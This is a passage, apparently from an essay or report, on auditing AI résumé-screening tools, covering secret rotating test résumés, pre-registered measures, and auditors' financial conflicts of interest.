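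A vendor that knows the test résumés can adjust its prompt until the tool passes, so the auditor should keep some of the résumés secret and replace them regularly. The auditor should also fix the groups, measures and sample size in advance and report every test. These steps don't remove the financial pressure on an auditor whose client can hire someone else next year. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A regulator could reduce the pressure by assigning auditors itself, or by repeating a random sample of audits on the configuration in use.
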